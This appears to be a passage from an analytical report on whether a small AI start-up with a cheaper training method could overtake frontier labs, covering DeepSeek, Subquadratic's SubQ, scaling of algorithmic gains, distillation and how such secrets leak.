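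Barnett counted only published innovations. If nine ideas fail for every one that works, and each takes the same compute to test, a discovery takes ten times the compute used on the successful idea alone. He also left out post-training and the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor change in file handling, because he didn't measure how much compute each innovation saved. So it shows that a small lab has enough compute for many kinds of research, but not how often such research produces a fiftyfold gain.

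### Showing that the gain holds at scale

Small tests can mislead in both directions. Josephson cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew much larger. A small lab that had thought of it first might well have dropped it.

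*SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, recounts how MiniMax built its M1 model with a mixture of standard attention and a kind that needs less compute. While MiniMax was developing its next model, M2, similar mixtures matched standard attention on the usual tests, but at larger scale they did clearly worse on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. MiniMax went back to standard attention throughout.

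Extrapolating from tests at several sizes reduces the risk of such surprises, but as with the LSTMs and transformers, a small error in the slope leads to a very large error in the prediction over five powers of ten. A newcomer can shorten the extrapolation by paying for larger tests. At the mid-2025 price, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000, one of 10²⁴ about $700,000, and one of 10²⁶, which the largest runs now exceed, about $70 million. Investors can see the results of the smaller runs before paying for the largest. If a method still shows a fiftyfold gain at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gain isn't shrinking with scale, somebody will probably pay for the next test.

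Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that anyone needs many full-scale tests. He points out that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though companies can do relatively few of the largest runs, which suggests that researchers extrapolate successfully from smaller ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher has. He thinks tests of that size can reveal most gains that depend on scale.

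Barnett and Josephson disagree less than it seems about whether a small lab can test new algorithms. If hundreds of H100s are enough, a well-funded start-up can do the tests and a university group usually can't. They disagree more sharply about American limits on chip exports. Barnett expects the limits to do little to slow the discovery of new algorithms in China, because Chinese labs already have enough hardware for most experiments. Josephson expects them to slow the largest discoveries. Barnett counts all innovations equally, while Josephson gives most weight to a few very large gains, which matter more to whether a newcomer could overtake the leading labs. But the transformer, the largest of these gains, needed less compute in its first experiments than about two-thirds of the other innovations on Barnett's list.

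### Many experiments or unusual ones

Large labs have an advantage in searching for large gains. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to test their ideas. It also cites the AI pioneer Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on hand-designed knowledge. A small group could discover such a simple method, but the labs with the most compute would benefit most from it.

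The labs also pay much more. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A start-up can't match that in cash, but it can offer researchers a larger share of the company and the freedom to work on an idea their employer has turned down, which is sometimes enough. Researchers who leave a frontier lab know roughly how good its unpublished methods are, so they are less likely to overestimate their own.

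Small labs have a better chance if the leaders aren't looking in the same places. Suppose 100 newcomers each have one unit of compute for experiments and five leaders each have 50. If every unit is equally likely to produce the breakthrough, the chance that a newcomer finds it first is

100 / (100 + 5 × 50) ≈ 29%

Now suppose the leaders spend only 5% of their experiments on unfamiliar methods, as Alexander's account of their caution would suggest, while the newcomers spend everything on them. The chance becomes

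100 / (100 + 5 × 2.5) ≈ 89%

This overstates newcomers' chances, because many of them will test the same ideas and some ideas won't work in small experiments. Any particular newcomer still has less than a 1% chance. But the result depends much more on how the leaders divide their effort than on how much compute they have, and outsiders know very little about that division.

Scarcity can also push a lab towards efficient methods. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that MiniMax was short of the fast memory that AI chips use, so its engineers designed M4, released in December 2026, to keep as little data there as possible. A new attention mechanism cut the data that the model stores about the text so far by three quarters, and another technique moved most of the rest to ordinary solid-state drives. In MiniMax's own test, M4 on a Huawei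 chip produced three times as much text as a rival Chinese model on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has 13% of the GB300's compute.

The comparison involves two different models, and MiniMax took the figures for its rival from a research firm. The saving applies to running the model, not to training it. MiniMax says M4 matches the best Chinese models on most tasks but lags well behind the best models from elsewhere. Its engineers worked out how to serve customers despite a shortage of memory. A lab with plenty of chips has less need for that kind of saving and may never look for it.

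### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small lab succeeding against larger rivals. It released its V3 model in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Josephson compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. V3 was at least as good on most tests, so DeepSeek had apparently trained a comparable model with one eleventh of the chip time.

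Most of that difference has a simple explanation. The compute for a training run is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each piece of text × pieces of text

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, about 15 trillion pieces each, so Llama needed about eleven times the compute:

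V3: 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1: 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Google researchers had used mixture of experts in language models since 2017. DeepSeek improved it by using smaller, more numerous experts and a new way of spreading work evenly among them. It also compressed the data that attention stores and did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. These were real advances, but the elevenfold figure comes from a comparison with a model that had an expensive design, which Scher's critic had also called inefficient.

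DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, although it had its own chips. It explains in its technical report that this figure leaves out earlier research and all the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. Many newspapers nevertheless reported it as the cost of building the model.

Barnett's list gives a minimum for the missing experiments. It includes five DeepSeek innovations, and the published experiments behind them took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of V3's final run. The true amount was surely larger. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax. If the same was true at DeepSeek, its research compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million in total, which is still very little compared with OpenAI's $5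 billion in 2024. But DeepSeek had access to substantial hardware, because its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted exports.

R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, was built from V3. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct ones. Over many attempts, the model learned to work through problems at length. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, again excluding the cost of V3 and of the research. OpenAI had shown with o1 that such training worked but hadn't published its method, so DeepSeek had to develop its own. It could test that method cheaply on a large model because it had already paid to train V3. A newcomer whose method requires training a model from scratch can't test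 it at that scale as cheaply.

DeepSeek has since stayed close to the leaders without passing them, though how close depends on the test. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence found that the lead of the best American models on the LiveBench test had shrunk from 15% early in 2026 to 3%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. On another widely used index, the same model scored 39.5, behind even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model that scored 43.4, according to International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* (2026).

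In October DeepSeek released an improved version. Tamindir's *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026), a Turkish report on the update, covers the company's own results on 11 tests. The new model beat Claude Opus 5 by 77 to 74 on a software test, but Opus 5 was ahead on six of the 11, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it led by 56.3 to 42.6. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 5 by October. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models within ten days in November. Lea now expects the American lead to grow again in 2027, according to Mediasat.

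DeepSeek clearly wins on price. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives its off-peak price as $0.60 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charges $40 for its best model. On the software test, DeepSeek estimates that a task costs $0.20 with its model and $6 to $12 with Opus 5. Low prices have attracted more customers than the company can easily serve. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* mentions a five-hour outage in October that some experts blamed on a shortage of compute. Nearly two years after R1, DeepSeek offers similar capability for much less money, and chips are still its main constraint.

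### Subquadratic

Subquadratic, a Miami start-up with $29 million in funding, made the boldest recent claim of a large gain. In May 2026 it announced SubQ, a language model that could read 12 million tokens (pieces of text, mostly short words or parts of words) at once. Most leading models could read about a million. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* claimed that the model needed almost 1,000 times less compute at that length.

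In a standard transformer, attention compares every token with every other. A text of n tokens needs about n² comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the work. Sparse attention compares each token with only a limited number k of others, which takes n × k comparisons. It is hard to choose the right ones for each text without first looking at all of them. DeepSeek's version uses a small network that needs little compute to score every pair, then computes attention only for the highest-scoring pairs. The scoring work still grows with n². Ramirez and colleagues calculate that above about 52,000 tokens, scoring takes more compute than the attention it is meant to save, and at a million tokens it takes 16 times as much.

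Subquadratic says the work required by its own selection method grows only in proportion to n. If so, the saving over standard attention doubles each time the text length doubles. The company's measurements for one layer of the network fit this, with a saving of 8 times at 128,000 tokens and 64.5 times at a million. Extrapolating to 12 million tokens gives a saving of about 770 times. The company also says that SubQ processes 0.13% of the pairs at that length, which is also about one in 770. "Nearly 1,000" is therefore a generous rounding.

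Many people doubted the announcement. One engineer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", a reference to the fraudulent blood-testing company. In June, Subquadratic published a technical report and results from Appen, which it had hired to test the model. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reports that SubQ's attention ran 56 times faster than FlashAttention and that the model scored 89.7% on a programming test. The model also found a planted sentence in a text of 12 million tokens in 49 of 50 attempts.

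These tests show that the model exists and can find things in very long texts, but they are weaker evidence of how well it thinks. The programming score counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. On a harder test of planning and carrying out financial tasks, SubQ scored 13%, compared with 18% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company's central claim is that the way the model chooses its pairs itself avoids quadratic growth. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* calls this unverified because the technical report leaves out how the model makes that choice. Will Depue, an independent researcher formerly of OpenAI, thinks the company may have something useful but says "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" that it has solved the problem.

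Subquadratic also built SubQ from an open model that somebody else had trained. Its engineers replaced the model's attention mechanism and trained it further on long texts. This is a sensible way for a small lab to test an idea, though critics saw it as a weakness in the company's story. Subquadratic could try a new mechanism in a capable model without paying for the original training, and it says it ran more than a hundred experiments with long texts. The approach only works for changes to one part of an existing design, so a lab with a new kind of learning algorithm would have no existing model to start from.

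Even if every claim about attention is true, SubQ doesn't need a thousand times less compute overall, because a transformer does other work as well. If attention makes up a share f of the compute and becomes s times cheaper, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times cheaper. Suppose s is 1,000. If attention is 20% of the work, the overall gain is only about 1.25. If it is 90%, the gain is about 10.

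The share depends on the length of the text. In a standard transformer whose layers are d numbers wide, attention takes up about n / (n + 12d) of the compute. With a width of 8,192, typical of a large model, and Subquadratic's own figures for the saving on attention, the results are:

| Length of text (tokens) | Attention's share of compute | Saving on attention | Saving overall |
|---|---|---|---|
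| 8,000 | 8% | none | none |
| 128,000 | 57% | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1 million | 91% | 64.5 times | about 10 times |
| 12 million | 99% | about 770 times | about 100 times |

The first row matters most for training a new frontier model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained mostly on passages of about 4,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 on passages of about 8,000, with longer texts added near the end. Subquadratic's method is no faster than FlashAttention below about 16,000 tokens. Even if attention took no compute, training on 8,000-token passages would cost only about 8% less. The share of training on long texts is probably growing as models take on longer tasks, which would make the method more valuable. But it wouldn't give a newcomer anything close to a fiftyfold gain on the training that produces most of a model's ability.

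In December 2026 the company released a second model, Savant, to the public. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a 575-fold saving on attention at 4 million tokens, the model's limit. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, asked why the limit was lower than the 12 million announced in May. Co-founder Alex Whedon said he wanted customers to get used to very long texts first.

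By Subquadratic's own figures, which nobody outside the company has yet confirmed, Savant slightly beats Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 at reasoning across several long documents, 84.5% to 82.2%. It is behind on software engineering, 66.4% to 71.0%, and on a test of scientific knowledge. *Efficiency is Intelligence* lists a price of $0.50 per million output tokens, close to DeepSeek's. So a start-up with $29 million has built a cheap model with one unusual ability, and it describes the model's intelligence as approaching that of a rival's second tier.

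### Start-ups with other methods

Other start-ups are betting on larger changes, and most have shown little relative to their funding. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three AlexNet researchers and later OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had published no model or test result by the end of that year. The company said at the start that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so its silence is weak evidence of whether it has made progress.

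Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. He wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from video, by predicting a summary of what will happen next instead of every detail. The clearest demonstration so far is V-JEPA 2, a system his colleagues at Meta trained in 2025 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in a new room, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but Meta supplied the compute, and the result doesn't show whether the approach can do the office work and programming that language models do.

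In 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters. The company reported that the model solved 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out rules from a few coloured grids. The organisation behind the test checked the model on hidden puzzles and measured 32%. It also found that the new architecture contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points. Most of the improvement came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly. A researcher at Samsung then did better with a simpler network of 7 million parameters.

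OpenAI's o3 had already solved about 76% of the hidden puzzles in December 2024, using vastly more compute. The two small networks were trained specifically on this kind of puzzle, and neither can write a program or hold a conversation. Their inventors tested a promising idea for very little money, but finding out whether it would help a general-purpose model would take a much larger budget.

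## Who gains more when training becomes cheaper

A newcomer that finds a much cheaper way to train AI, and proves that it works, can overtake the leading labs only if it gains more from the method than they do.

### Why the biggest spenders usually get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens when a dollar of training buys more performance. They write this as

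performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into computation and depends on chips, and f_a converts computation into performance and depends on algorithms. Both improve over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label 93% of a standard set of photographs correctly, and by 2021 it cost $5.

When an improvement makes training cheaper, more people can afford to reach a given capability (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the amount they already spend (the performance effect). The access effect is easier to notice, because a small company can now afford to match last year's best model. But the leaders have meanwhile used the same improvement to build something better.

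Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains some new ability, Capability X, once its performance passes a threshold. They give no numbers, so suppose the three spend 1,000, 100 and 10 units, efficiency rises tenfold at each stage, and Capability X takes 10,000 units of effective compute:

| Stage | Large investor | Company | Individual | Who has Capability X |
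|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | nobody |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | the large investor |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | the investor and the company |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | all three |

Everyone eventually gets Capability X, but the large investor gets it first and is the only one to have it for a whole stage. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, a stage lasts about 1.6 years. By the time the company catches up, the investor has ten times the effective compute that Capability X requires, which may be enough for the next capability.

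The example assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that companies can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions make smaller companies look more competitive than they are, because the leaders have increased their budgets fastest and keep many of their improvements secret. The third makes them look less competitive, because a small company can rent a leader's model or download an open one.

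A newcomer can get ahead of a larger investor with a method that nobody else has. If the company in the table had a private hundredfold gain at stage 0, it would have 10,000 units of effective compute and reach Capability X one stage before the large investor.

### Gains that widen or narrow the gap

The performance effect isn't always equal, because a method's gain can depend on the size of the training run. If g(C) is the gain at compute C, and both sides use the method, the gap becomes

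new gap = (C_L / C_N) × g(C_L) / g(C_N)

Suppose the newcomer trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and the leader with 10²⁵, and the method gives the newcomer a fivefold gain:

| How the gain behaves | Newcomer's gain | Leader's gain | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every size | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Doubles with each tenfold increase in compute | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Disappears by the leader's size | 5 | 1 | 2 |

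Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training, had about the same advantage over an older rule at every size they tried. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with compute, so the transformer helped the biggest spenders most.

The best-documented gains that shrink as models grow come from attempts to improve on AdamW, a later version of Adam. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives, several of which had claimed to train models twice as fast. Much of that advantage came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW, which became up to twice as fast when the researchers changed a single setting. With every method carefully tuned, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as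 fast in those with 1.2 billion. If a newcomer got the larger gain and a leader the smaller one, a tenfold gap would shrink only to 7.9-fold.

Researchers may also be able to restore a fading gain. A follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), changed how Muon, one of the alternative optimizers, controls the size of a network's parameter values. The new version kept a 20–30% advantage at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with longer training.

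A training method's effect on fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, can also change with model size. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 600 small models with Muon or AdamW and then fine-tuned them. Muon always did better in the initial training, but once the models had been trained on enough text, the AdamW versions learned the new task better and lost less of their earlier ability. On mathematics questions, the reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter in models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 in models with 600 million. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on nearly 40 tokens per parameter, so a lab that had tested Muon only on small models might have expected an advantage that a large model wouldn't have. However, the largest of these test models is hundreds of times smaller than Llama, and the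 large Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained with a version of Muon.

A gain that fades with scale can't put a newcomer ahead of a leader that also has the method. Suppose the gain is 20 at the newcomer's size and disappears at the leader's. The newcomer's effective compute is then 2 × 10²⁵, twice what the leader gets from its full budget. But the leader can match the newcomer by using a tenth of that budget to train a model of the same size with the same method.

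### When returns flatten or a task has a ceiling

The gap in capability could shrink even if the gap in compute doesn't. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8. They use a standard formula for the loss:

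L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

If starting compute is 10²⁰ FLOP, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the difference has fallen to about 0.09. Both models' losses are approaching the same limit, and the leader's is already so close that more compute barely lowers it.

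Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the real data inconclusive. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best have been catching up with the best models at any price. But when the researchers compared models by their number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They also doubt that their model applies when an AI learns from its own practice, since the AI may then learn more than human text can teach.

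*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving the same three researchers, shows how much the result depends on the measure used. It proves that the poorer developer eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but never does on most measures without one.

One example is the length of task that a model can complete. If a task consists of n independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes half of all tasks of length

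n ≈ 0.69 / ε

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 690. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. One estimate is that halving the error rate takes about 90 times more compute. A leader with fifty times as much compute as a newcomer could then handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and this ratio would stay the same as both developers improved. Real tasks don't divide so neatly into independent steps, but the calculation shows how a leader can keep an advantage on important work after its lead on a test has disappeared.

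Performance on some narrow tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognised more than 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, and a cheap phone can beat the world chess champion. Customers who need only tasks like these have no reason to pay for a leading lab's model. Ceilings seem much less likely in science or programming, where there are always harder problems. The leading labs are also increasing their budgets rapidly, which suggests they don't expect returns to flatten soon.

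However, a ceiling or flattening returns would not put the newcomer in front. The leader in the $1,000 example has the lower loss in every year after the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal in trading, lawsuits or any other contest where the reward goes to whoever is better. A leader that has lost its advantage in quality may still keep its customers because its model is built into products they already use.

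### When the leader can't use the method, or doesn't

A newcomer could get ahead if its method made most of the leader's resources useless. If the method can use only a share u of the leader's compute, the condition for overtaking becomes

g_N / g_L > u × C_L / C_N

If the leader had fifty times as many chips as the newcomer, and a new method worked on only a tenth of the leader's chips, the newcomer would still need a fivefold advantage from something else to catch up. If the method worked on less than a fiftieth of them, the newcomer would be ahead without any other advantage. Such a method would be very unusual, because the leaders' chips can train almost any neural network, and the leaders could buy whatever new hardware it required.

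It is easier to imagine a method that makes little use of the leaders' data. Frontier labs have spent years collecting and filtering text, and they learn from their customers' conversations. A system that learned mainly by acting in the physical world would need different data, and a robotics company might have more of it. A leader could pay to collect such data, but catching up would take time.

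The leader might also not adopt the method because it doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it. Epoch AI suggests that labs with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a frontier lab is more likely to stick to proven recipes because a failed training run costs it many times more. But a frontier lab can test a method without risking a full-sized run. With fifty times the newcomer's compute, it could repeat the newcomer's whole run using 2% of its own compute budget. Once there is good public evidence for a method, it would be strange for every leader to refuse to run such a small test.

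The most plausible of these reasons for a newcomer to gain more than the leaders is therefore that the leaders don't know its method, though this advantage lasts only until they learn enough to copy it. If the newcomer publishes the method, or its staff soon take it to other labs, one of the less likely reasons would also have to apply.

### Compute and company methods in 809 models

The 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how much compute and private methods have mattered so far. They fitted this formula to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

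ln(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The score is corrected for guessing. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, and the company term measures how much better or worse a company's models are than expected from their compute and date. The remainder is specific to each model.

The estimate for b is 0.79, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79 ≈ 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score about 69%. Dividing a company's term by b converts it into compute. Microsoft's term is 1.407, which gives

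10^(1.407 / 0.789) ≈ 61

Microsoft's models did as well as those a typical small developer trained with about 61 times more compute. DeepSeek's figure is only 2.3. All the major developers did better than the small ones on this measure, which suggests that newcomers usually start with worse methods as well as less compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Another 47% is specific to individual models, and most of the rest depends on the company. For the best models of each period, the researchers attribute most of the performance to compute, including 77% for Llama 2 70B in the first period and 88% for GPT-4.5 in the last. They summarise this as 80–90% at the frontier.

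They also broke down two changes over time, in the units on the left of the formula:

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, which alone would explain more than all of its improvement over Llama 2. Minitron, a small Nvidia model, used a fiftieth as much compute as Google's Flan-UL2 and scored slightly higher. Better methods made up for the difference, and about half of that came from Nvidia's own techniques. Private methods have therefore done more to reduce the compute needed for modest models than to improve the best models. Some of these techniques may not be inventions,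 because the researchers count learning from a stronger model as one of them.

The figures for the frontier depend on uncertain estimates of compute. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, so the researchers relied on an outsider's guess. If that guess is ten times too high and b is right, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the improvement. Compute remained the largest source of progress at the frontier when the researchers left out the models whose compute was guessed.

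The study's estimate for DeepSeek seems to contain a larger error. It puts V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 18 times the true figure, apparently because it counts all of the model's parameters instead of only those used for each token. This overestimate makes DeepSeek, the best-known challenger, look much less efficient than it was, at least for V3.

The researchers also tested whether extra compute had become more valuable over time, as it should if new methods help large runs most. The estimates rose slightly, but they were too uncertain to tell whether the rise was more than chance. The test is too weak to rule out gains like the transformer's.

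The study is even weaker evidence about a new paradigm. All 809 models are language models, and the formula describes how that one family responds to compute. Someone who had fitted the same formula to LSTMs in 2016 could have measured precisely how they improved with scale and learned nothing about the transformer. The researchers also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked data on how much compute these used while answering. When they included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest cause. So the study is good evidence that a newcomer won't overtake the leaders by making slightly better language models, but it doesn't show how likely someone is to find a new paradigm.

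### Inventing, copying and distilling

Epoch AI assessed whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by asking whether invention, copying and distillation each help those labs more than they help the leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that invention helps newcomers catch up, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay better. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the biggest advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. However, labs with fewer resources might have been able to make some of the same discoveries, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some may not have needed much compute.

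Copying helps poorer labs follow the leaders, but the leaders can copy too, especially when a challenger publishes its model. Researchers also move in both directions between leading and poorer labs. In one economic study that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. This doesn't suggest that copying could replace nine tenths of a lab's budget, although the result isn't directly comparable to a saving in compute.

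Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps whoever is behind, because it provides some of the benefit of the leader's training without the cost. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Ordinary training would have needed several times as much compute to match the results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and hundreds of times as much or more on a mathematics test.

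Savings on one test can be misleading, so Epoch AI also looked for models that did well on many. The open model Olmo 3 beat similar models while training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of its training. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini, which is probably several times smaller, in only about 56% of comparisons. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

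A leading model's answers are easy to collect for training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the answers of its Claude models. If MiniMax had 10 million exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic alleges, and each contained about 10,000 tokens, it collected 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in distilling R1.

But distillation can't transfer all of a large model's knowledge to a small one. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. The leaders can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers. And a lab that wants a model to reason well in many situations probably still has to train it by trial and error, which takes more compute.

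If distillation cuts the compute a newcomer needs by a factor of five, a tenfold gap becomes twofold and a fiftyfold gap becomes tenfold. In the second case, a newcomer could overtake the leader with a private method that gave slightly more than a tenfold gain, instead of more than fiftyfold. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because distillation saves compute only on abilities the leader's model already has, and a newcomer that wants to go further has to do the rest of the training itself. Distillation might not work at all with a new paradigm. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to gain little from imitating language models, in which case its inventors would have to close the whole gap with their own method.

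Epoch AI describes its evidence on all three as limited and asks readers for better data.

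## How long a breakthrough could stay secret or ahead of imitators

A newcomer that overtakes the leading labs with a secret method stays ahead only until those labs learn the method, unless the newcomer uses the time to gain something they can't copy.

### How methods get out

The newcomer can choose not to publish its method. A patent would give it little protection, because American patent applications normally become public after 18 months, and a company can rarely prove what its rivals do inside their own data centres. But silence doesn't stop someone else from publishing the same idea, as Kleinberg's work on ranking web pages shows. Secrecy also makes it harder to raise money. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay. A newcomer can let investors test its model without explaining how it works, but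 outsiders still doubt the main claim of Subquadratic, which left the crucial step out of its technical report.

Staff are harder to control. Suppose ten people know the whole method and each has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With only three such people it would be 27%, so a small company can keep a secret better than a lab with hundreds of researchers. It can also give its staff shares that they lose if they leave early. But California, where most of the frontier labs have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing employees from taking files, but does much less to stop them from using what they remember. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before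 he left. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million, which a frontier lab might consider a low price for a fiftyfold gain.

Once the newcomer sells a product, everyone knows the result is possible. Epoch AI calls this a four-minute-mile effect, after Roger Bannister's running record, which others soon matched. The newcomer can hide the model's reasoning and charge a high price to conceal how little compute the model needs. Rivals can still study what the model does and train on its answers (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports Anthropic's early estimate that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around them. When a model edits and tests code on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action it takes. A leading lab could use records of these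 actions to copy some of the newcomer's abilities without learning how it trained the model.

A thief could take the trained model or the code that trains it. A rival could run the stolen model at once, but would need the code, or someone who understood it, to build a better one. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A start-up has fewer machines to protect but can't afford that much security work. It also has to trust its employees. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. They said he had copied files for about a year, and a jury later convicted him.

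Founders who control their company can refuse to sell it, but a leading lab can then try to hire the people who run it. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and after Sutskever refused, it hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross. A year earlier Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back its founder Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer.

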